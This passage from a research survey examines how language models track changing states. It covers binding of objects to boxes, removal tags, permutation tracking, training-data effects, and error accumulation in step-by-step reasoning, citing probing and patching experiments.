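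The amount of data could matter as much as its form. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the “Induction Bias” in Sequence Models* that most of the evidence against transformers consists of failures outside the training range, especially on longer sequences. The cutoff lengths are evidence of this kind. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore compare how much data transformers and recurrent networks need to succeed within that range, under several kinds of supervision. Li and colleagues used a single, generous amount of data, so their results don't show how little would have been enough.

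The researchers acknowledge in MIT's news article about the study, *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), that they worked with small models and synthetic data. Because model size had little effect in their experiments, they expect that fine-tuning a much larger model, such as GPT-4.1, would give similar results. This is reasonable for fine-tuning, although it extends the trend far beyond the sizes they tested. Belinda Li also suggests in the article that giving a model more layers to use when it answers, instead of more written steps, would let it build deeper trees.

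It is less clear whether a model would build such a tree without fine-tuning, which the team said still needs to be tested.

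## How do pretrained models answer questions about boxes whose contents have changed?

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) gave early evidence that language models update an internal record of a situation as a text describes changes to it. The researchers fine-tuned BART and T5 to predict the next instruction or turn in two kinds of text. One was people's instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid, and the other was transcripts of a game in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. They did not train the models to report the state. They then trained linear probes to read facts from the models' internal representations, such as what a beaker held or whether a chest was open.

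The table gives the percentage of individual objects, and of complete states, that the probes got entirely right.

| | Beakers: objects | Beakers: states | Game: objects | Game: states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Best model trained from scratch | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
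| Guessing that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

Pretraining evidently mattered more than fine-tuning. But complete states were hard to recover, and Kim and Schuster found that the beaker probes succeeded mainly on unchanged or emptied beakers.

Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the models use this information. They took one text that emptied the first beaker and another that emptied the second, then copied the vectors for the second beaker from the second text into the first. If the model then treats both beakers as empty, its next instruction shouldn't use either. With T5, 75.4% of the generated instructions met this condition, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. So the vectors influence what the model writes, although the experiment covers only the easy case of emptying a beaker in a single step.

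Another problem with treating these results as evidence of a running record is that BART and T5 have an encoder, which processes the whole input in both directions before the model writes anything. The beaker probes read the final contents from the vectors for the words of the starting description, which come before all the instructions. Those vectors can reflect the final contents only because the encoder uses later text to compute them. In most current language models, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so a later update can't revise the vectors for an earlier sentence. Such a model has to store the change somewhere else or work it out when needed.

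### How a model links an object to its box

Even when nothing changes, a model has to link each object to the right box. Researchers call this *binding* and have studied it in much more detail than how models handle changes to a box's contents.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that pretrained models give the two members of a pair matching tags. In one of their texts, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. The vector for each country is approximately a sum,

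v(country, k) = f(country) + b(k)

where f(country) identifies the country and b(k) is the tag for pair number k. The vector for each person includes a corresponding tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping only the two countries' tags. LLaMA 30B then answered that Alice was in Bangkok and Bob was in Paris. Its accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's tags as well restored it to at least 97%, and adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The tags also work fairly well across tasks. On texts with three pairs, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for that task's own tags and 33% for guessing. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the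 model used a different method.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that the tags lie in a small subspace that mainly encodes order, so a tag means something like "first pair" or "second pair". *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes another subspace for binding. When the researchers shuffled the text, this subspace kept its overall structure, and they could still use it to steer the model's answers.

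For boxes, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the route from the question to the answer. They gave Llama 7B lists of seven boxes with no updates, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". Four groups of attention heads do most of the work:

1. At the first "F", heads collect information from the clause about the apple.
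2. At the "F" in the question, heads look back to the first "F" and copy information about where the apple comes in the list.
3. At the last word, "the", heads copy this information from the "F" in the question.
4. In later layers, other heads at the last word use it to attend to "apple" and copy the word into the answer.

The four groups contain 72 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of each of the remaining heads with that head's average output, the model still got 66% of the questions right, the same as the full model. Patching showed that the middle two groups mostly carry the object's place in the list rather than its name. If their output is patched in from a different list, where the question is about the third box, the model names the third object in its own list.

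The same heads account for most of the accuracy in versions of Llama 7B that other groups had fine-tuned on conversations or arithmetic. One arithmetic version answered 82% of the questions correctly, and the original 72 heads alone were enough for 73%. This supports the idea that fine-tuning can strengthen a method the model already has. But none of this fine-tuning was on boxes, so the result may not hold for models trained intensively on a tracking task.

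*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar method in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger model with general instruction tuning. In the paper's stories, two people each fill a container with a drink. By the middle layers, the vector for a drink contains its own order tag and those of the person and the container, which together serve as an address. The question produces a matching pointer, which attention uses to find the address and fetch the drink's order tag. The paper calls this kind of retrieval a *lookback*.

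The model first retrieves the answer's position in the story, such as "the first drink", and only later the word itself. Prakash and colleagues showed this with a patching experiment. In one story, the correct answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned. They replaced the last token's vector with one from a different story, where the answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. In layers 34 to 52, the transplant changed the answer to beer, the first drink in the original story, which wasn't the correct answer in either story. Beyond layer 56, it changed the answer to tea. Prakash and colleagues point out that a model can't predict what a question will be about, so it makes sense to leave addresses throughout the text and look things up when needed.

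Order tags work less well in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups of items. Suppose that the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is about Tim. They replaced the last token's vector with one from another text, in which the second pair is Ann and pie and the question is about Ann. The new answer depends on the information that this vector carries:

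| Information in the vector | New answer |
|---|---|
| the second pair | jam |
| the pair with Ann | ale |
| a direct pointer to "pie" | pie |

All three kinds of information affect the answer. Order dominates at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle of a 20-item list it determined only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the right place. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore model the score for item i as

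Y_i = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

The first term is a bell curve around the item indicated by the order information, and σ is larger for items in the middle of the list. The other terms add a bonus to the items indicated by the name and by the direct pointer. This formula matched Gemma's predictions with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with only a sharp order signal scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all the items as equally likely. Long stretches of filler text blurred the order information further, especially for items in the first half of the list.

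### From fixed contents to updates

In these binding studies, the answer always appears in the text next to the thing the question asks about. Updates make the task harder because the model has to combine several sentences and leave out objects that are no longer in the box. Tang and colleagues studied how three pretrained models (CodeLlama-13B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B) do this, mostly with prompts that contained only the puzzle and the beginning of an answer. In one example, the peach starts in Box 1, the apple in Box 0, and the clock and jar in Box 2. The updates are "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The prompt ends "Box 1 contains the", and the correct answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

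Tang and colleagues found evidence that models work out only the contents of the box in question, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. They trained one set of probes to read from the last token which box each object was in, and another to read whether each object was in the queried box. If the model kept a running record, the first set should succeed. For CodeLlama-13B, the first set stayed below 0.3 accuracy on the objects mentioned in the text, with about 0.12 expected from guessing, while the second reached nearly 0.9. A third set could easily tell which objects the text had mentioned. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

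The 0.9 is only slightly above what a probe would score by always answering "no". With seven boxes, most of the objects in the text are not in the box the question is about, so that probe would be right about six times out of seven. The table gives two more useful measures for CodeLlama-13B: how many of the objects in the box a probe finds, and how many of the objects it reports are really there.

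| Where the probe reads | Accuracy | Objects in the box that it finds | Reported objects that are in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in each update | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Last word of the prompt | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first row concerns the contents of the box at that point in the text. Accuracy there is almost the same as at the last word, but the other two columns show that the contents are much easier to read at the end. This difference is stronger evidence than the headline accuracy that the model gathers most of the information only after the question appears. It is not conclusive, because Tang and colleagues read only the last layer for the updates, while the lookback study found binding information in the middle layers. A linear probe can also miss information stored in an unfamiliar format, as happened with the colours of Othello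 discs.

The model could still apply the updates one at a time after it reaches the question, with one layer adding the watch and a later layer adding the apple. If so, the earlier contents of Box 1 should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues trained probes for the contents after each relevant update and found no such order. Probes for earlier contents were less accurate than those for the final contents and did best in about the same layers. Whatever accuracy they had probably came from the overlap between earlier and final contents, since each update changes only a few objects. Llama 3.1 70B didn't show the order either.

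The models were not very good at the task with these bare prompts. CodeLlama-13B gave the complete, correct contents at most 29% of the time, even when Tang and colleagues left out empty boxes. Llama 3.1 70B did so between 26% and 56% of the time, depending on the number of updates to the box, and between 57% and 91% with instructions and two worked examples. The researchers mostly analysed cases where the model got the answer, or at least its first object, right. Even so, a model might use a somewhat different method with a better prompt. CodeLlama-13B shows signs of this, since worked examples changed how the effect of a removal spread to nearby boxes.

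### Put, remove and move

Adding an object works much like binding in the original list. Tang and colleagues traced how CodeLlama-13B names a newly added object and again found four groups of heads. The groups at the last token shared many heads with those used for the starting contents. The groups at the box numbers shared few, but the groups that first link an object to its box did a similar job in both cases, since the researchers could swap them without much loss. Both sets of heads also used the same subspace to pass on the object's position in the text.

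CodeLlama-13B had trouble combining a box's starting contents with objects added later. In a test with a single addition, the first object it named was correct 91% of the time, but its full answer was correct only about 19% of the time. It often listed only the starting contents or only the added objects, and rarely both.

Removing an object is harder to study, because success means a word doesn't appear. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for each object with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0". The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, probably because it made clear that the answer should be an object. It raised the apple's score the least, so the apple's rank fell. The apple's rank also fell, though by less, when the question was about a box other than Box 0.

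This suggests that the model marks the apple as gone without fully accounting for which box it left. To find the mark, the researchers trained probes to classify each combination of object and box as absent, present or removed. Within a removal sentence, the probes could read this information both at the object's name and at the box number. When the researchers erased it at the name in an early layer, the model started to list the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number made no difference.

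The model has information linking the removal to a particular box, but it seems to rely on the tag at the object's name. For additions, however, erasing the tag at the box number made the model leave out the new object while keeping the others. A removal tag that applies to every box works in the original boxes test, because each object appears in only one box and removals always name the box that contains it.

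When an object is moved, the model combines the two methods, tagging the object as removed and linking it to the new box. Erasing the removal tag has the same effects as in an ordinary removal, and erasing the link has the same effects as in an ordinary addition.

The tags at the box numbers weaken later in the text, where a probe reads them less accurately, and the decline is roughly linear. The tags at the objects' names stay about equally readable, leaving out moves, where the object is named before the box it leaves. Tang and colleagues suggest that written steps help because they break the task into shorter texts with stronger tags. That is plausible for additions, which depend on the tag at the box number, but less convincing for removals, because they depend on the tag at the object's name, which barely weakens.

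Code training doesn't seem to cause the global removal tag. The drop in ranking after a removal from a different box also appeared in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which the researchers describe as models without code pretraining, though not in Llama 2 7B. They also haven't found how the last token gets the tag. When they treated the tag as a signal about position, like the one for additions, they saw the expected change in at most about 15% of cases.

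### Three failures that the removal tag predicts

If a removal applies everywhere, a model should make mistakes in situations that the original boxes test leaves out. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 puzzles for each of three such situations:

- **Removal from the wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Two objects with the same name.** There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and another pill in Box 3. "Remove the pill from Box 0." Box 3 should still contain the jar and the pill.
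- **An object that comes back.** Box 0 holds the apple and Box 1 holds the peach. The updates take the peach out of Box 1 and then put it into Box 0, which should now contain both.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object, and how often the object reappeared in these failed cases when the researchers erased the removal tag at whichever single layer worked best.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: left out | Repaired | Llama 3.1 70B: left out | Repaired |
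|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two objects with the same name | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| An object that comes back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The failure rates alone could exaggerate the tag's effect, because CodeLlama-13B often leaves out objects anyway. Erasing the tag gives stronger evidence. In the first two situations, it brought back the missing object in most of the failed cases, so the tag probably caused those failures.

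The first situation is also a slightly unfair test. Someone who says "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 may have mixed up the boxes, and a helpful listener might remove the hat anyway. The example with two pills is not ambiguous in this way, but the 70B model still left out the second pill more than a quarter of the time.

The third situation depends on the order of the updates. If the peach comes out and then goes into Box 0, it ends up in Box 0, but if it goes in and then comes out, it is gone. A method that collects tags without their order can't distinguish these cases. Erasing the removal tag does little to help CodeLlama-13B here, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to work out which update came last. Llama 3.1 70B made this mistake only 1% of the time, or in about three puzzles, so its 50% repair rate is practically meaningless. Its low error rate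 shows that it doesn't always treat a removed object as gone for good. The global tag therefore describes the smaller model better than the larger one.

### How this differs from the tree in fine-tuned models

The fine-tuned models in the permutation study also process updates in parallel, but they combine neighbouring updates into larger ones, with the order built in. The pretrained models seem to collect separate facts and put them together at the end:

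| | Pretrained models on boxes | Fine-tuned models on permutations |
|---|---|---|
| Where most of the combining happens | at the end of the question | throughout the sequence |
| What the model combines | objects and tags from different sentences | neighbouring updates, then larger groups |
| What the result covers | the box in the question | the whole state |
| Order of updates | sometimes ignored | preserved |

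Probes don't find a box's earlier contents in the model's earlier layers. This is evidence against the model applying one update at a time, but it doesn't rule out combining updates in a tree, because the partial results in a tree aren't earlier states.

Another experiment by Tang and colleagues is a more useful test of whether the model combines updates in a tree. If it did, the later of two neighbouring updates would come to hold the effect of both. Tang and colleagues trained probes at each box number to classify every combination of object and box in the text so far, including earlier removals. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes did little better than guessing among the three options, which suggests that tags stay in their own sentences instead of building up. The mistakes about order also fit a model that collects facts separately.

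A study of arithmetic found a similar concentration of work at the last token. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, gave Llama 3 8B sums of three numbers to solve without written steps, which it got right 99.4% of the time. Then they restricted the exchange of information between tokens in three stages:

1. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's vector with an average over many sums with the same token in the same place. This removed any information about the other numbers.
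2. In the next two layers, only the last token could collect information from the numbers.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token had to finish the calculation alone.

The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model had solved, so the model doesn't need to add the first two numbers at the second number's position and carry the result forward. It could still add two of the numbers and then the third in the remaining layers at the last token, so the experiment doesn't rule out step-by-step addition there. Sums are also an easy case for late gathering because the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

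Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from the fine-tuned ones because the boxes text names the objects. Each update names the object it affects, so the model can answer "What is in Box 1?" by looking up words in the text and selecting which to keep. An update in the permutation task describes how positions change without naming the objects in them, so no single sentence shows where an object ends up. The same is true of the English version of that task, which uses instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3", and Pythia seemed to use a tree there. Ordinary language therefore doesn't prevent a model from combining updates.

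Training could be just as important. Li and colleagues' training rewards a model for having the whole state ready after every update. But a story or a program might mention many objects and later require information about only one, so a model can do well by waiting until it is clear which one is needed.

The existing experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the models that used a tree had both a different task and different training. One test would be to fine-tune a model to report the contents of every box after every update, then repeat the probes. This would show whether training alone can produce a running record or a tree. The opposite test would be to give updates that name no objects, such as "Swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2", to a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, and examine how it finds the answer when it succeeds.

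## Why do pretrained models track fewer updates than transformers could?

If each layer doubled the number of updates combined, a transformer with 12 layers could combine 4,096 updates. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses about four layers for each doubling, but even at that rate, an 80-layer model such as Llama 3 70B has enough depth for 262,144 updates. Yet in Rezaee and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after five swaps among three people unless the model was prompted to write out its steps.

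Sums are an even clearer case, because the order of the updates doesn't matter. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of their numbers. Without written steps, none of the models could reach 80% accuracy on lists of more than six words, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters and Kimi K2 with about a trillion. Sinha and colleagues point out that a transformer can in theory add a list of any length with a fixed number of layers. In other tests, models did much better when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them.

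A shortage of layers can't be the main reason, because Pythia-160M has just 12 and tracked 100 permutations after fine-tuning. Pretrained models must be failing to use depth they already have, and their training is the obvious place to look for the cause.

### Training text rarely shows the state

Unlike the training data in the permutation study, ordinary text and code show the state only now and then. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, imitated this with their records of Python sessions, like this made-up one:

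```
>>> a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
>>> a, b = b, a
>>> b, c = c, b
>>> print(c)
1
```

When a model learns to predict the next token of such a record, tracking the state helps it only at the last line. The swaps are random, so knowing the state doesn't help predict them. Each print shows only part of the state, because a complete one would let the model ignore everything before it.

The first experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on records with five variables and 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy dropped quickly as prints became less frequent, from one per command to one every four commands. When a command could rearrange all five variables, the model didn't learn the task.

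Siems and colleagues also trained models with 280 million parameters from scratch on 15,000 records, with up to 64 commands and at most eight commands between prints. The transformer failed again. DeltaNet, a recurrent design closely related to Gated DeltaNet, succeeded in all five runs when β could go up to 2, and it still worked on records that were longer and had fewer prints than those it was trained on. A single head in layer 12 did the tracking. It kept β close to 2, the setting that swaps two stored values. The model lost its tracking ability when the researchers restricted that head, but not when they restricted any other head in the layer.

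DeltaNet's success shows that the records contain enough information to learn from. But the 15,000 records, each with up to 64 commands, total fewer than a million commands, whereas Li and colleagues' models saw 90 million correct states in each pass through their data. The transformer might have learned from records with rare prints if it had seen a hundred times as many. The study also doesn't measure how often real text reveals a state, so applying its result to pretraining is an inference.

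Models may learn state tracking less well from real programs than from these records. Siems and colleagues give the example of code that swaps two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. Someone reading the code can't tell whether the swap happened and has to keep track of both possibilities until a later line shows which one occurred. Calls to outside services cause the same problem.

### Practice at one length barely helps with another

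Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how many training sequences a small network needs before it can reliably answer new ones of the same lengths. Their main task was addition that wraps around to 0 at m, which is parity when m = 2. They compared a six-layer transformer with recurrent networks, including the LSTM, and trained them all from scratch. The table gives the number of sequences needed for parity when training mixes all lengths up to a maximum.

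| What the training data shows | Network | Up to 5 inputs | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | Transformer | 37 | 549 | not learned |
| | LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| The running result at each input | Transformer | 27 | 313 | 2,000 |
| | LSTM | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Running results written out after the inputs | Transformer | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| | LSTM | 45 | 692 | 13,400 |

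A transformer trained only on final answers needed more than a quarter of the 2,044 possible sequences of two to ten zeros and ones to learn the task. For lengths up to 20, it failed even with nearly all of the roughly two million possible sequences. It didn't find the simple counting solution, which needs only one layer.

Written steps were the best format for the transformer and the worst for the LSTM, which had to store all its inputs before it could start writing. Written steps helped the transformer more as the number of states grew. For addition modulo 5 with up to 20 inputs, the transformer needed 1,700 sequences with written steps and 2 million with the running result at each input.

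To find out whether practice at one length helps with others, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared one network trained on all lengths with separate networks for each length:

κ = (N_2 + N_3 + … + N_L) / N_joint

N_n is the number of sequences needed to learn length n alone, and N_joint is the number needed to learn all the lengths together. If a network learns one update rule and reuses it, κ should be well above 1. It was for recurrent networks in the formats that suited them. For transformers, κ was about 1 or lower in every format. With written steps it was only 0.28, so a single transformer needed about 3.6 times as much data to learn all the lengths as separate transformers for each length needed in total. The pattern was the same for permutations of five objects.

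Pretrained models may fail after so few swaps because stories and programs presumably contain many short chains of updates and few long ones. If learning to follow three swaps doesn't help a model follow ten, the model will start to fail at about the length where examples become rare. Testing this would require counting the chains of each length in a model's training data and comparing the counts with its accuracy at that length.

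The exact data requirements probably don't carry over to larger models. The six-layer transformer couldn't learn to add ten numbers modulo 100, even when trained with the running result at each input and on up to 16 million sequences. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to track 120 states over 100 updates from 900,000 sequences, but they were much larger, had already been pretrained, and were held to a looser standard for success. The differences between architectures and formats are more reliable than the exact data requirements. Across the experiments, networks with a high κ also tended to handle sequences twice as long as those in training, but this is a correlation, and both results could come from having learned a reusable update rule.

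### The same network after different training

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* provides the clearest evidence that training matters. It tested 275-million-parameter networks of the same design after general pretraining and after training directly on StateBench problems with 8 to 256 assignments.

| Level | Transformer, pretrained | Transformer, trained on StateBench | Gated DeltaNet (β up to 2), pretrained | Gated DeltaNet (β up to 2), trained on StateBench |
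|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | good up to 8,000 tokens, then chance | learned, but not for all lengths | good | learned for all lengths |
| New values | gets worse with length | learned, but not for all lengths | about 50% on the longest texts | learned for all lengths |
| Swaps | chance | not fully learned | chance | learned up to about 10 times the training length |

For Gated DeltaNet, the comparison is decisive: its failure on swaps after pretraining can't be due to its architecture.

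Too little training on state tracking only partly explains the transformers' limits, because training them directly didn't fully teach them swaps, even at the lengths used in training. They did learn constants and new values at those lengths. Beyond 256 assignments, performance depended on how the transformer encoded each token's position. The version with rotary encoding, a common method, kept working up to about ten times the training length, while the one without any position encoding got worse immediately.

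This seems to contradict the permutation study, in which transformers tracked five objects over 100 updates almost perfectly. The difference may arise because StateBench's training sequences give the full state only at the end. This explanation would fit the results with Python records, but the studies also differ in many other ways, such as the number of variables and the wording of the updates.

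### How many steps affect the answer

Tasks also differ in how much of the history a model has to get right. StateBench measures this as *sensitivity*, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. If a program sets x to 4, then 7, then 1, then 2, only the last step matters, so the sensitivity is one quarter. If it adds those numbers to x instead, every step matters.

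The median sensitivity is 0.08 for both constants and new values, 0.76 for additions and 0.75 for swaps. The frontier models did worse on additions and swaps than on constants and new values. Among problems with swaps, the directly trained models also did worse on those with higher sensitivity.

This evidence is all correlational. A problem in which more steps matter probably also has fewer overwrites and longer chains of swaps, and either of those could cause the errors. Sensitivity also can't be the whole explanation. Additions and swaps have nearly the same median sensitivity, yet Gated DeltaNet learned additions at all lengths and swaps only up to a certain length. Constants and new values have the same median, but pretrained models do worse on new values. Training on the swap problems in order of increasing sensitivity made almost no difference, except for a slight improvement in the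 transformer with rotary encoding.

In CruxEval, a benchmark that asks what short Python functions will output, many programs have very low sensitivity, many have very high sensitivity, and fewer fall in between. This suggests that a model can understand a good deal of code, but not all of it, by finding the latest value of each variable. That may be one reason extra training on code improves results with boxes without making models good at long series of swaps. However, CruxEval is a test set and may not resemble the code that models learn from.

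### When small errors add up

Models can get around the limit on depth by writing out their steps. In the 2025 test, GPT-5 with thinking switched on could add the numbers for 2,176 words, while models that answered immediately could manage only six. WMIP showed a similar gain on shorter problems. Models that write out their steps still fail on long sequences, but for different reasons.

The simplest is that small errors add up. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, then the chance of n correct steps in a row is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that gives about 37% after 100 steps. The length at which the chance of success has fallen to s is

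n = ln s / ln p

With s = 0.5, this comes to 69 steps at 99% step accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Small improvements in step accuracy can therefore make a model much more reliable on long tasks.

Some results fit this calculation well. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) measured how much of each arithmetic procedure ten models completed in their written work before the first error. The average was 88.8% of the steps in five-step procedures and 28.4% in 95-step ones. A constant step accuracy of about 96% gives the first figure and predicts about 25% for the second. But an average over ten models can hide a rising error rate, because the best models produce most of the long procedures that go well. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error at every length, but tracking errors, such as using the wrong number or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors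 as the procedures got longer.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step falls as the task goes on. In another version of their task, the model received one word at a time and gave the new total after each, without writing anything else. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first word, but after 15 words fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, 86% of runs would have been free of errors.

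Researchers considered the growing length of the text and the model's own earlier mistakes as possible causes. To separate the two, they rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at the 100th word. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

- With no errors in the record, smaller models still did worse at the 100th word than at the first, so length matters in its own right. The weakening tags in the boxes study could be part of the reason. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect.
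- The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the next answer was, even for the largest models.
- Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to those answers.

So when models don't think first, one mistake makes the next more likely. The causal evidence for this is good, because the researchers controlled the mistakes. But this effect can't explain why Qwen3-32B's error-free runs end so early, because it only begins after the first mistake. It matters most in tasks where a model could otherwise recover.

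*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead models the error rate as rising steadily, by about 0.1 percentage points per step. That rise alone would reduce the chance of 100 correct steps to less than 1%. The paper infers its error rates from overall accuracy at different lengths, not from steps that follow a correct history, so the rise could come from longer texts, earlier errors or both.

A written mistake can also cause later errors without making the model any worse at updating. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number 400 records in sequence without thinking. It made no numbering errors in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number in the model's past answers by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. Reminding the model of the true count before each record corrected the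 numbering in every run within two steps.

The model was evidently adding one to the last number it had written. This takes very little computation, but it provides no way to correct a wrong value. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record caused numbering errors in every run, while the model's other work on the records showed no clear change. As Serval says, counting up by one may be just continuing a pattern, so the perfect score doesn't show that Qwen3-8B could maintain a more complicated state for as long.

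### Working out the state or remembering it

Written steps could help a model by giving it more computation before it answers and by leaving notes it can consult later. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separated these two effects with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models had to archive the unlocked log files in a small file system without touching any locked files. Occasional messages announced that a certain file's lock had been toggled, without giving its new setting. The full history stayed in the prompt, so a model could always work out the current state by counting toggles since the last stated value.

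The researchers measured the share of attempts to move or delete a file that involved a locked one. In episodes of eight turns, the results were:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning before each command | 1.4–2.3% | 3.4–4.8% |

The ranges cover three conditions that differ in how much of the earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Deleting all of it made little difference, so most of the benefit came from reasoning at the time of each decision. Keeping earlier reasoning helped more in 16-turn episodes, where it reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

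Notes also go out of date. In one test, an earlier note correctly listed a file as unlocked, but a toggle announced in a new message then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the note was missing. With reasoning, these errors fell from 31 to 21. In all 21, the same file had also been toggled earlier. Numbering the messages roughly halved such errors. The model seems to have confused the new toggle with an old one.

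The clearest evidence about tracking comes from asking models directly whether a file was locked. Mouseli and Moayedi measured how often a locked file got a higher "locked" score than an unlocked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 for files that hadn't been toggled since their value was last stated. After an odd number of toggles, it scored 0.28, well below guessing, because it tended to repeat the old value. With reasoning, it scored 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after an odd number of toggles, with or without reasoning.

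Repeating the last stated value is the same kind of shortcut as in the basic boxes test. Tracking a toggle only requires knowing whether it has been flipped an odd or even number of times, so the theoretical limits on transformers don't explain the failure. The failure fits the explanation that models learn the shortcut in training, since in most text the last stated value of something is still correct.

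However, most of the forbidden commands weren't tracking failures. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were on files whose last stated value, "locked", was still correct. Adding a table of every file's current state just before the command reduced the share of attempts that broke the rule from 49% to 32% on one set of saved histories, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. Much of the benefit of reasoning therefore came from helping the model apply the rule to a state it could already report.
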